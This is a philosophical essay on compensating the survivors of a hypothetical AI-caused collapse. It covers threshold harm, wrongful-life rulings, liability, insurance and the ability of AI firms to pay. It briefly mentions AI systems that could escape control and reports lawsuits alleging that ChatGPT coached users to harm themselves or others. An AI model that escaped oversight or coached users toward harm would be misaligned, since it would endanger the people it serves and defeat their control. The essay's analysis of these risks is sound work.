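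The numbers are large enough to matter. By 2100 the chance of a catastrophe is 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, and such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of the world's 8.3 billion people. Suppose also that the gap in disease deaths forecast for 2050 held in every year from 2030 to 2100. The two costs would be:

extra expected deaths from catastrophe: 0.08 × 830 million = about 66 million

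extra deaths from the three diseases: 1.15 million × 70 = about 80 million

Neither figure is reliable. The first is a minimum, because a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of the population. If one of those 8 percentage points were a chance of extinction, that point alone would account for 83 million expected deaths instead of 8.3 million. The second is probably too high for these three diseases, since the gap would take years to open, but it leaves out every other disease that AI might help to cure. Still, the calculation shows that a defender of Slow cannot dismiss the harm from delay as trivial.

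A better reply is that people could prevent many of these deaths without Fast. Many of the forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would make the main difference, because poverty and poor health systems are why people keep dying of these diseases. Effective drugs and mosquito nets already exist. A society that chose Slow and paid for them might leave fewer people below the threshold than either policy would alone. But rich countries could have paid for them decades ago. If we know that a society will choose Slow and then do nothing for the poor, we should judge Slow by that outcome, not by what the society could have done.

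It is also uncertain how much Fast would help the worst off. If AI progress was rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The forecast for developing economies was close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025, so their growth rate would rise by less. OECD's *AI potential futures* suggests that AI could reduce poverty and widen access to essential services, but only if people deploy and govern it properly. That condition matters because a society that rushed AI development might also neglect to share its benefits.

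The answer also depends on how well-being is measured. Forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay near its present 5.4 out of 10 however fast AI advanced. If the threshold were a level of life satisfaction, Fast would lift few people over it. It seems more plausible that the threshold is meeting basic needs, in which case a million fewer deaths a year is a very large benefit, even if the survivors are no more satisfied than people are now.

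Slow is still not clearly right, because the threshold could favour Fast if Fast would mostly help people who lack food and medicine and its disasters would be brief. If Fast's benefits would mostly go to people who already have enough, and a collapse would last for centuries, the threshold favours Slow. A society could also combine the two, speeding up medical uses of AI while delaying the systems that seem most likely to escape control.

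The cost of delay is a weaker objection to Mara's claim to compensation. Even if Fast was the better choice because it saved more children from malaria than it left in Mara's position, she would still be at 20, and the children's survival would do nothing to meet her needs. The child who dies under Slow may also have a complaint, but it is more naturally directed at governments that could have paid for her treatment than at a company that took longer to build a safer system. That would change if the company already had a cure and withheld it.

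## What compensation would have to restore

If choosing Fast wronged Mara, the invented survivor who lives at 20, anyone who offers to compensate her needs to know how much is enough. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg has done enough when the cyclist is as well off as she would have been without the accident. Mara would not exist without Fast, so her compensation needs a different standard.

### The threshold as the stopping point

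Meyer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives each kind of harm its own standard of full compensation. After comparative harm, compensation is complete when the person is as well off as she would have been without the act. After threshold harm, it is complete when she no longer falls below the threshold. With the threshold at 50, the amounts due for people's levels of well-being are:

Mara, at 20: 50 − 20 = 30

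Ines, at 80: nothing, since she is already above 50

Meyer applies the rule to Robert, a descendant of enslaved people, who gets nothing on the comparative standard because he owes his existence to the kidnapping. Under the threshold rule, he is due compensation if he is below the threshold today and the treatment of his ancestors helped to put him there. If he lives at 35 because his family never escaped the poverty that slavery left them in, he is due 15 to bring him up to the threshold. If he is a surgeon living at 75, he is due nothing. He also has no claim of this kind if he lives at 35 only because of a skiing accident.

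On this view, slavery matters to Robert's claim only through its effects on him. The wrong that slavers did to his ancestors doesn't by itself entitle him to anything. That may seem unfair to the surgeon, but a claim based on the original wrong would belong to his ancestors, and he would have to show that he had inherited it.

The same encyclopedia entry describes an argument from George Sher that needs no threshold. A government that expels people from their homeland and then fails to compensate them wrongs them twice. Their children would not exist without the expulsion, but those children would have been better off if the government had paid their parents what it owed. This argument could support compensation for the first people born after an AI collapse. Tomas, who was alive when the society chose Fast, is due 50, the difference between his 20 and the 70 he would have had. If he is still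 unpaid when his daughter is conceived, she will be worse off than if somebody pays him after that. The comparison has to start after her conception because an earlier payment might have led Tomas to have a different child.

Sher thinks such claims can weaken over the generations, as people's lives come to depend more on what they and their parents did and less on the missing payment. The claims might also grow if the wrongdoers' heirs keep inheriting the gains. Mara was born several generations after the choice, so it would be hard to say what she would have had if somebody had paid her great-grandparents, but her shortfall is much easier to measure.

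### Matching the people who might have lived

In 2021 Evie Toombes, a British show jumper with spina bifida, sued her mother's doctor. The court accepted that he had failed to advise her mother to wait a few months before conceiving and to take folic acid, which reduces the risk of the condition. With that advice, her mother would have had a different, healthy child. Toombes won on liability, although her life is well worth living.

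McMahan argues in *Compensation for Wrongful Life?* that damages in such a case are not compensation in the strict sense, because they cannot return Toombes to any position she has lost. He considers whether she could instead claim to be made as well off as the child her mother would otherwise have had. This claim is attractive when Toombes is compared with a hypothetical second child, whose doctor made the same mistake shortly after she was conceived, when folic acid would still have prevented the condition. If a court gave the second child millions and Toombes nothing, the difference would seem to depend arbitrarily on a few weeks' difference in when the mistake was made.

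For Mara, the equivalent baseline would be the people who would have lived under Slow, usually at 70. The table compares this baseline with the alternatives and adds a survivor of a milder collapse who lives at 60. All three people were born long after the choice.

| Baseline | Due to Mara, at 20 | Due to a survivor at 60 | Due to Ines, at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own life without Fast | No such life | No such life | No such life |
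| Never existing, set at 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Other people's level under Slow, 70 | 50 | 10 | Nothing |
| The threshold, 50 | 30 | Nothing | Nothing |

Compensation that matched Mara's life to other people's would give her more, but McMahan shows that this standard has strange implications. A woman wants a child, and several equally suitable friends offer to be the father. On a whim she picks the ugliest, and has a rather ugly child. Another choice would have produced a different, better-looking child with a slightly better life, yet it is hard to believe that she owes this child damages for the difference. If she had disfigured a good-looking child on a whim, that child would have a much stronger claim. McMahan concludes that failing to create someone better off generally supports at most a weaker claim than making an existing person worse off.

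The threshold rule works well for the ugly child, who almost certainly has enough. It works less well for Toombes, who may also have enough if we consider her life as a whole. But she has to be fed through a tube, which suggests that she falls short in one respect. If the threshold is a list of needs that each person should be able to meet, rather than a single score, the rule can give her a claim to medical help without implying that her life has gone badly.

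The kind of deprivation may matter too. McMahan describes a view on which causing someone to exist with a condition that makes her suffer is as serious as causing that suffering to an existing person, but causing her to exist with a condition that only limits the good things in her life is less serious. On that view, Mara's claim about hunger and untreated illness would have full strength, and any claim about missing out on education or travel would be weaker.

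### The years before anyone pays

If someone raises Mara from 20 to 50 when she is ten, she has enough from then on, but she has already spent ten years 30 points below the threshold. Read strictly, Meyer's rule is satisfied, since she no longer falls short. McMahan suggests that damages might also include benefits to offset what a person has already suffered. If Mara has forty more years to live, making up the whole amount would require:

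10 years × 30 points ÷ 40 years = 7.5 extra points a year

Mara would then live at 57.5, which is more than enough. Without an addition like this, whoever owed the money would save by delaying. Paying Mara at forty would settle the same debt as paying her at ten, even though she would have spent thirty more years in hardship. The addition may seem odd for a sufficientarian to ask for, but a defender of the rule can allow it by applying the threshold to her life as a whole as well as to each year of it.

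Some shortfalls will remain however much anyone pays. Nobody can currently make life good for a child with Tay-Sachs disease, which destroys the nervous system and usually kills in early childhood. If the collapse left survivors with illnesses that doctors could not treat, whoever owed them compensation could make them more comfortable but could not raise their welfare to the threshold of 50.

### What makes it compensation

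Pavel also lives at 20, because a volcanic eruption ruined the harvests where he was born. Nobody caused the eruption. Like Mara, he is 30 points below the threshold, and a sufficientarian thinks others should raise him to 50 because he does not have enough. The same reasoning covers Mara. Ordinary distributive justice would therefore give her the same 30 points, so it is unclear what she gains if they are called compensation.

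One difference is that Mara can identify someone who caused her position. Meyer's rule requires this causal link, and the link gives her a claim against a particular party instead of against everyone. McMahan explains why that party should pay. Once a child has a harmful condition that money can relieve, either the child goes on suffering or someone else pays. If one person is at fault for creating this situation, justice requires that person to pay instead of letting a child who did nothing suffer.

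This also determines who should pay first. Suppose a charity raises Mara to 50 before the developer has paid anything. If the developer's only duty was to help people in need, it now owes her nothing, because she is no longer in need. If it owed her compensation, the charity has paid the developer's debt and can reasonably ask for reimbursement, whereas a charity that raised Pavel to 50 would have no one to reimburse it.

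Mara doesn't get priority over Pavel for every kind of help, though. If he were at 10, a government spending taxpayers' money would have good reason to help him first, and how Mara became poor would not change that. The developer's compensation would still go to her.

The developer might also owe Mara an acknowledgement that it wronged her, which nobody owes Pavel. If an anonymous donor gave her 30 points and the developer denied any wrongdoing, she could reasonably feel that the developer had left something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses victims who died before anyone compensated them. It seems to many people that past wrongs matter because of what the victims suffered as well as their effects on people now alive, and that the living can have duties to dead victims. After a collapse, such duties might include keeping an honest public record of who died and why.

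These answers explain who should pay first and what the payer owes besides money, but the critic is right that they do not show that Mara is due more than Pavel. Threshold compensation gives a survivor no more than a just society would give her anyway, and if the developer has gone bankrupt, Mara's claim to material help is in practice the same as Pavel's. Tomas, by contrast, can compare his life with the one he lost, so his 50 points would take him well past the threshold, which is more than distributive justice alone would give him.

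### Benefits that come with an injury

A developer may reply that AI has given people more than it has taken from them. Seana Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) describes a well-known case relevant to this defence. A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortable, but he can't land there or contact them. He flies over and drops gold ingots worth millions of dollars each, taking care to miss people. One ingot hits an islander and breaks his arm. The islander keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall.

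Shiffrin thinks that the rich man has still wronged the islander and owes him amends. She would judge him differently if he had broken an unconscious man's arm while saving him from something worse. In her view, we may sometimes injure people without their consent to protect them from a greater harm, but not to give them what she calls a pure benefit, which is a good that does not prevent or remove any harm.

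Some benefits of AI are like the gold. If Fast leads to comfortable people living at 80 where others would have lived at 70, the extra wealth does not excuse the injuries that came with it. A drug that stops children dying of malaria is closer to the rescue, so a developer could more plausibly use it to justify some danger. Even then, the developer might owe something to those it injured, particularly if the drug went to other people.

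McMahan uses a similar case to show how the wrongdoer's intentions matter. A careless taxi driver crashes on the way to the airport and breaks his passenger's arm. She misses her flight, which crashes and kills everyone on board. He has saved her life, but only by luck, and McMahan thinks he still owes her damages. If the driver had known the plane would crash and had no other way to stop her from boarding, crashing the taxi could have been the right thing to do. Developers who set out to cure diseases have a better defence than the careless driver, because they intend at least some of the good they do. But good intentions are not always enough, since Shiffrin's rich man had them too.

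The gold case is also a problem for Meyer's disjunctive formula, under which either threshold harm or comparative harm is enough for compensation. The islander has not suffered threshold harm, because he has more than enough even with a broken arm. He has not suffered comparative harm either, because he is better off than if the rich man had left him alone. Under the formula, then, there is no harm to compensate. Anyone who thinks the islander is due something needs an account more like Shiffrin's or Harman's, on which a broken arm is a harm however well the rest of life is going. Under such an account, people living at 80 could also claim for particular injuries that AI had caused them.

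Mara doesn't need that extension. Her level of 20 already includes any good AI has done her, such as medicines that outlasted the collapse, and she is still 30 short. Those 20 points have already reduced her shortfall from 50 to 30. If the developer deducted them again on the grounds that it gave her that life, leaving a debt of 10, it would be counting them twice.

### Repairing a loss of safety

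Suppose that Ines, whose level of well-being is 80, depends all her life on AI systems that have a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year. With sixty years left to live, she has about a 5.8% chance of seeing such a failure. If people owe one another safety as well as well-being, she may have a claim even though nothing has gone wrong.

Money is a good remedy for a danger that people can pay to avoid. A tenant in an unsafe building can use it to move out, but a general failure would reach Ines wherever she went. Money could make up for fear, or for precautions she has already paid for. McCarthy suggests that someone frightened by a risk should be guaranteed more than the cost of the injury, because otherwise the fear would go uncompensated. If Ines has never been afraid, though, a payment would make her richer without making her safer.

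Services and reserves, such as trained medical staff and stores of food, can limit the damage from a failure but do not make the failure less likely. They also have an advantage over cash, which may buy very little after a collapse.

Ines and Mara both need institutions. Ines needs an authority that can shut down a dangerous system, while Mara needs hospitals, schools and courts. Giving Mara 30 points' worth of money would not help her much if there were no surgeon to pay. Rebuilding a hospital would help her and all her neighbours, including people like Pavel who have no claim to compensation. That is a good reason to rebuild it, but it makes it hard to say how much of the cost counts towards the debt to Mara.

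Reducing the remaining danger is the remedy that most directly gives Ines what she lacks. If engineers cut the yearly chance of failure to 0.01%, her chance of seeing a failure over sixty years would fall from 5.8% to 0.6%. They might have to do it gradually, because suddenly turning off systems that supply food and electricity could cause the hardship they were trying to prevent. Nothing can make her past years safe, but if she came through them without injury or worry, it isn't clear what repair would involve beyond acknowledging that somebody put her life at risk.

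### Whether a developer can pay in advance

On McCarthy's theory of rights, paying beforehand does not make it permissible for a developer to impose a risk. Leaving a neighbour a cheque, for example, would not make it acceptable to play Russian roulette on her. Compensation is a duty that follows an infringement, and only the person's consent or a large enough expected good can make the infringement permissible.

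A developer also can't ask Ines or Mara for consent, because they don't exist yet. McCarthy thinks we should normally ask people before infringing their rights, unless asking would be unduly difficult. The developer would therefore have to justify the infringement by the good it expected to do. Some burdens may be too great for any amount of good to justify, and killing a large part of the population is probably one of them.

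The form of an advance payment matters as well. McCarthy treats a payment equal to the expected loss as full compensation for bearing a risk, at least for someone who cares only about averages. In Fast, the expected shortfall is 3, so the developer could give everyone 3 points before the danger began:

no collapse: 80 + 3 = 83

collapse: 20 + 3 = 23

People who already have more than enough get a little more, while the survivors are still 27 points short. A guarantee to raise any survivors to 50 has the same average cost (0.1 × 30 = 3), but all of it goes to people who need it. This is a stronger reason to prefer a guarantee than the ease of administration McCarthy emphasises.

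A guarantee of this kind could affect whether Fast was permissible, because it would reduce the harm itself rather than pay for permission to cause it. If stores and equipment reliably kept survivors at 35, the expected shortfall would fall from 3 to 1.5, and if they kept everyone at 50, it would fall to zero. But they would not help the people the collapse killed, or survivors like Tomas who had lost more than the guarantee covered.

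### What courts have allowed

Judges have had to decide what to award a child who would not exist without the defendant's mistake. In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), the Supreme Court of California became the first state high court in the US to allow such a child to sue, according to Laufer's casenote of the same name. Hearing specialists had failed to recognise that Hope Turpin was totally deaf. Her parents, who did not know that the condition was hereditary, then conceived her sister Joy, who was born with it too.

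In *Turpin v. Sortini*, Joy's lawyers asked for general damages for her being born deaf and special damages for the cost of her extra teaching and equipment. The court refused the general damages because a jury would have had to compare being deaf with never existing, and it saw no rational way to do that. It did allow damages for the "extraordinary expenses necessary to treat the hereditary ailment" (quoted in *Scope of damages recoverable in a “wrongful life” case*, a summary by the law firm GMSR). The majority thought it made little sense to let the parents, but not the child who needed the care, recover these costs. Justice Mosk, dissenting with Chief Justice Bird, thought it inconsistent to allow one kind of damages and refuse the other for the same wrong.

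Mosk had a point, because if Joy had no injury, it is unclear why anyone should pay to treat it. The threshold rule offers an explanation. The extra teaching brings Joy closer to a standard that other children reach, and we can work out its cost without comparing her life with never existing. But the word "extraordinary" would be a problem for Mara, because after a general collapse everyone around her lacks food and medicine, so her needs are not unusual. A court would have to measure them against a fixed standard instead of against her neighbours' needs.

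In *Harriton v Stephens* (2006), the High Court of Australia refused to award even the cost of care. Alexia Harriton was born with severe disabilities after a doctor failed to diagnose her mother's rubella, and her mother would have ended the pregnancy if she had known. Six of the seven judges rejected the claim. Justice Crennan, who wrote the leading judgment, held that nobody could compare a disabled life with non-existence, so Harriton could not prove that she had suffered any damage. Justice Kirby, dissenting, thought that courts could put a value on her needs and that refusing to do so protected careless doctors.

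The Dutch Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view in 2005. A midwife had failed to arrange genetic tests despite a family history of chromosomal disorders, and a girl called Kelly was born with severe disabilities. The court accepted that Kelly had no right to have her mother end the pregnancy, but it allowed both Kelly and her parents to recover damages, including damages for Kelly's own suffering. It held that judges can estimate a loss they cannot calculate exactly, so the impossibility of an exact figure was no reason to award her nothing. This reasoning addresses the problem of precision, but not Crennan's objection that there was nothing to estimate.

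English law avoids the comparison in some cases by statute. The Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976 lets a child sue over an event before conception that affected a parent's ability to have a healthy child, and it treats the disability as a personal injury suffered at birth. This statutory baseline helps explain how Toombes could win while admitting that better advice would have led to somebody else being born, rather than to her being born without the disability.

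In the *Perruche* case of 2000, France's highest civil court was as generous as the Dutch court. Nicolas Perruche was severely disabled because his mother had rubella during pregnancy, which a doctor and a laboratory had failed to detect. She had said that she would end the pregnancy if she was infected. The court let Nicolas recover damages for the harm from his disability, without comparing his life with never being born. Many disabled people objected that the ruling treated their lives as an injury, and doctors feared a wave of claims.

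In March 2002 the French parliament reversed the ruling by passing a law that bars anyone from claiming damages merely for having been born. Parents could still claim for their own loss if the medical error was serious enough, but not for the lifelong cost of the child's disability, which became a matter of national solidarity. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2005 that France could not take these claims away from parents who had already begun proceedings. Under the law, a child like Nicolas who was born later had the same kind of claim as Pavel. He could ask his fellow citizens for help because he needed it, and the amount he received would depend on how much they were willing to provide rather than on the doctor's mistake.

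## Who would pay, and how much

Compensation must be owed by someone in particular, unlike the help French taxpayers give disabled children out of national solidarity. After an AI collapse, the debtors could be the companies that built the systems, their investors, the governments that let them go ahead, and anyone else who profited. The size of the debt affects which of them could pay it.

### A bill for the collapse

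Mara, the invented survivor who lives at 20, needs 30 points to reach the threshold of 50. Suppose that it costs $10,000 to raise one person by one point for life, and that one billion people are born into the collapsed world. Both figures are invented. The debt after a collapse is then:

30 points × $10,000 × 1 billion people = $300 trillion

That is more than twice what the whole world now produces in a year. Before anyone knows whether the collapse will come, the expected debt is this sum multiplied by its probability:

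Fast: 0.10 × $300 trillion = $30 trillion

Slow: 0.01 × $300 trillion = $3 trillion

Choosing Fast instead of Slow therefore adds $27 trillion to the expected debt.

If a point cost $1,000 instead, all these figures would be a tenth as large. A single price is also too simple, because the first few points might come cheaply from clean water and vaccines, while the last few would need surgeons and universities. The number of claimants is just as uncertain. Each further billion people born at 20 would add $300 trillion. But if somebody raised the first billion to 50, their children might start life with enough, and the debt would stop growing.

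A developer might ask for a 10% discount because Slow carried a 1% chance of collapse, so a tenth of the danger would have existed anyway. That is a reasonable argument against Tomas's claim, since he was alive at the time of the choice and might have ended up at 20 under Slow too. It does not work against Mara's, because she would not have existed under Slow and so could not have lived through a collapse there.

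### Charging for the risk and paying for the result

If Fast leads to the collapse, survivors are owed $300 trillion. If it doesn't, people like Mara never exist, so they have no claim. Neither outcome produces a debt of $30 trillion.

The expected debt can be used to price the decision. A developer that had to pay an extra $27 trillion before choosing Fast would choose it only if it expected to gain more than that. This would be true even if the government spent the money the next day. Paying the actual debt is a different problem, because somebody must have $300 trillion worth of help available when it is hardest to provide.

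Insurers normally solve both problems by pooling risks. If 1,000 factories each have a separate 10% chance of causing $300 million of damage, an insurer can charge each one $30 million and collect $30 billion. About 100 will have accidents, costing about $30 billion in total. But a general collapse can't be pooled this way, because there is only one world to insure. A fund that had collected the expected debt would hold $30 trillion and would owe either nothing or ten times that amount.

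Investing early would reduce the amount needed today, but only if the economy kept growing. If the debt fell due in a hundred years and investments grew by 3% a year, about $15.6 trillion today would be enough to pay all $300 trillion. But a collapse would destroy much of what the fund owned. Shares in AI companies would probably become worthless, and government bonds would depend on taxpayers who were themselves at 20. Even a fund that kept its money could buy only the food and medicine that people were still producing, so handing out $300 trillion among the survivors would mostly raise prices.

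So the fund would have to buy grain, seed, tools and medical supplies before the collapse and store them where they were likely to survive. Ordinary investments would work better if the disaster were partial. If half the world escaped, its farms and factories could supply the other half, and a fund that had invested there would still have something to spend.

### Three ways to divide the debt

Philosophers debating who should pay for climate change usually consider three principles, which divide the cost by contribution to the problem, gain from it, and ability to pay. These principles can give very different results. Suppose that Fast involves a careless start-up, a more careful market leader with far more customers, and a government that licensed them both. The table divides the extra $27 trillion among the three, using invented shares.

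| Debtor | By contribution to the risk | By gain | By ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 60%: $16.2 trillion | 10%: $2.7 trillion | 1%: $0.27 trillion |
| Market leader | 20%: $5.4 trillion | 60%: $16.2 trillion | 9%: $2.43 trillion |
| Government | 20%: $5.4 trillion | 30%: $8.1 trillion | 90%: $24.3 trillion |

Charging each party according to its contribution fits the idea of compensation best, because Mara's claim is against whoever caused her position. But the start-up would then owe the most, and it would go bankrupt long before paying the full amount.

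Each company's contribution to the risk may also be impossible to measure. Imagine that one company's AI can break into any computer network, another company's AI runs most of the power stations, and there is a 10% risk that the two systems cause a collapse. If a collapse needs both systems, removing either would remove the whole risk, so each company seems to have contributed all of it, and their shares add up to 200%. If either system would be enough to cause the same collapse, removing one changes nothing, so neither company seems to have contributed anything, and their shares add up to zero. Neither set of shares can be used to divide the compensation between them.

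One way to divide the compensation is to average the difference each company makes to the risk across every possible combination of companies. With five companies there are 32 combinations, and we would need to know the risk for each. Researchers don't even agree on the risk from AI as a whole. After a collapse, the records that might show whose system failed could be gone.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan), the law professor Gabriel Weil considers a model that one company builds, a second adapts and a third sells. Most American states have joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the responsible companies. That company can then sue the others for their shares. Other states let a victim collect from each company only the share that matches its fault. Joint and several liability would suit Mara because she could leave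 the companies to divide the damages among themselves, but in practice the company with the most money would pay most of them.

Governments contribute to the risk by permitting it, and they usually outlast companies. But their money comes from taxpayers, so if Mara's own state owed her $300,000 after a general collapse, she and her neighbours would have to provide it. A claim against a foreign state that had permitted Fast and escaped the worst of the collapse would be worth much more to her.

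Dividing the debt according to gain has the advantage of reaching investors. Shareholders can normally lose only what they put into a company, even if it leaves debts unpaid, and an investor who sold before the company collapsed would otherwise keep the profit. The sums can be large. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* reports estimates that each of Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth about $20 billion when the company was listed in November 2026, and that the investment firm ICONIQ Capital held about $30 billion.

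But many people other than investors would gain from Fast, including patients whose illnesses it cured, and few would want to charge them. The non-identity problem also arises again. If a founder's great-granddaughter inherits a fortune made from Fast, she is no better off than she would have been without Fast, because she would not have existed. A defender of this principle has to argue instead that the debt attaches to the fortune, whoever holds it.

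Dividing the costs by ability to pay would get people fed, but it would give Pavel, whose poverty came from a volcano, the same claim as Mara, so it is better as a fallback. Those who contributed to the risk should pay first, those still holding the profits should pay what the contributors cannot, and states that can afford it should cover the rest. If the survivors need help before anyone has settled these questions, the states should pay up front and recover the money later.

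### What a 1% risk is worth to someone alive

The economist Charles Jones has made a better-known calculation about AI risk, which gives much larger sums per person. As Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, explains, American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth:

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person

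This is more than the average output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000 a year. How much a society should spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of national income. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

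The same 1% chance of being in Mara's position adds only $3,000 per person to the expected debt (0.01 × $300,000). Jones's figure of $100,000 is much higher because it is based on what living people would give up to keep the lives they have. That measure doesn't apply here, since someone not yet conceived has no life to keep and Mara has not lost hers. Her $300,000 is the cost of giving her enough.

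The $100,000 in Jones's model pays for prevention, so nobody would receive it as compensation. To show that it is owed to future people, we would need to show that they had a right to that protection and did not get it.

Jones leaves future generations out of the main case but includes them in another. If a society also cares about as many future people as are alive now, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. This is a good reason to spend more on safety, but most of the lives counted are ones that extinction would prevent. Those lives add to the impersonal case against ending humanity but give nobody a claim to compensation. The method transfers more easily to children born while the danger lasts, because they will have lives to lose.

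### Sharing a windfall

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, made one of the earlier proposals for sharing the profits from AI. Companies would voluntarily sign a binding promise to give away part of any windfall, meaning exceptionally large profits from advanced AI. In their illustrative version, a company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. They imagine a company making a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion:

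1% of $2.412 trillion + 20% of $2.32 trillion = about $488 billion

The money would go to the common good, such as support for people who had lost their jobs to AI. Because payment depends on profit rather than harm, a company would pay in the futures where Fast goes well. Ines, who lives at 80, might receive something. Mara would probably get nothing, because a company that had caused a general collapse would be unlikely to make a record profit afterwards.

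A signatory could instead give the money to a reserve for survivors, but it would take about 55 years of such payments to reach $27 trillion, and the profits might arrive only after the most dangerous period was over. O'Keefe and colleagues did not design the clause for catastrophes, so its limited use to Mara is not a fault in the proposal.

### Making near-disasters expensive

Nobody can sue after extinction, or collect damages larger than any defendant could pay. Weil (2024) therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, courts add punitive damages for the worse harm it risked.

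In an example Weil gives Filan, the chance that a system would kill a million people was one in 10,000, and the chance that it would wipe out humanity was one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is:

(1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) + (8 billion ÷ 1,000,000) = 100 + 8,000 = 8,100

At $10 million a life, that comes to $81 billion. Weil would spread this sum over the smaller cases that courts can handle, assigning more to those where preventing the harm would also have made the disaster less likely. A court could in principle add the debt owed to future people. A one-in-a-million chance of the hypothetical collapse would add $300 million.

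The money would go to whoever had suffered the smaller harm. Mara would get none of it after a collapse, though the threat of such damages might make one less likely. Weil cares mainly about that threat, and argues that juries' estimates can be rough as long as they are not consistently too high or too low.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that using punitive damages this way would work. Harms that reliably signal a larger danger may be hard to find, courts would have to guess how closely a harm was connected to that danger, and companies might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. The damages might also violate the US Constitution. Weil accepts that current law requires malice or recklessness and limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensatory ones.

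### Insurance and state indemnity

Governments could require developers to insure against catastrophe. The insurance would pay injured people directly, but only up to the policy's limit. Weil told Filan that existing policies stop at around $10 billion, although he thought insurers might go higher. If raising one survivor to 50 costs $300,000, then $10 billion would help about 33,000 of the billion people in Mara's position. Even a $1 trillion policy, the limit Weil assumed in his paper, would help only about 3.3 million.

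Trout, also in 2024, proposed that the government cover what private insurers cannot. Developers of the largest models would have to pay a fee for each training run, and in return the state would take on their liability for disasters. Governments already do something similar for terrorism and nuclear power. Trout argues that the state already carries this risk, because it could hardly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster, and so may as well charge for it.

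Each developer's fee would depend on the danger. American nuclear operators paid a fee based on the maximum power of each plant, which gave them little reason to run it more safely once they had built it. Trout would instead ask experts, including the developers, to estimate the chance of various disasters. They would earn more, under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, if their answers turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory this rewards honesty, if people expect most others to be honest too. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

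Trout recommends spending the fees on AI programmes in the public interest, particularly safety research. That may be the best use of them, but it would leave no fund to pay Mara. Her payment would depend on the government's ability to raise money after the collapse, and Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay after an existential catastrophe either. The fee is a good way to charge for the expected debt, but a poor way to pay the actual debt unless the government spends some of the fees on physical reserves.

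### Bills and lawsuits since 2024

Since then, legislators and campaigners have proposed making it easier to hold developers liable. The Rhode Island General Assembly (2025) considered a bill, which Weil supported, that would make developers liable when their systems injure people who are not users, unless the user was at fault or the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. In February 2026, members introduced another liability bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), which went to the House Judiciary Committee. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argued against a federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

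The Future of Life Institute's model law, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), comes closer to Mara's case. It would make developers of the most advanced systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Mara would still need a court to accept that people can be harmed by something they owe their existence to, and she would need a defendant with money left to pay her.

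Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raised their insurance costs by more than the extra safety was worth. This objection is weaker for people born after a collapse, because they could not have insured themselves beforehand.

In November 2026 four American non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not compensation. The order would stop the companies from developing or releasing anything more capable than their best current models, according to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026). The complaint also relies on a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense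 that an AI acted on its own. That law would matter to Mara, because without it a developer might blame an AI that owns nothing.

Athrappully adds that the complaint cites Anthropic's warning to the American financial regulator that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, compulsory private insurance would suit only smaller disasters. Eight states have separately sued OpenAI for financial penalties, but Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that those cases concern claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. Such penalties normally go to the state and would not create a fund for future people.

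### What the companies could afford

Two of the leading developers now have very large revenues and no operating profit. These are the figures for July to September 2026, from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*:

| Company | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion |
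| OpenAI | $10 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |

The revenues are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

If both companies kept earning at this rate and handed over all their revenue, they would need about 250 years to pay $27 trillion. Profit is a better measure of what they could spare, and neither had any. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, but at that rate it would need about 6,900 years to pay the same amount.

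Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026 and a net loss of about $104 billion. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of this loss to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors could convert into shares. These notes became more valuable as the company did, so the loss is weak evidence of whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

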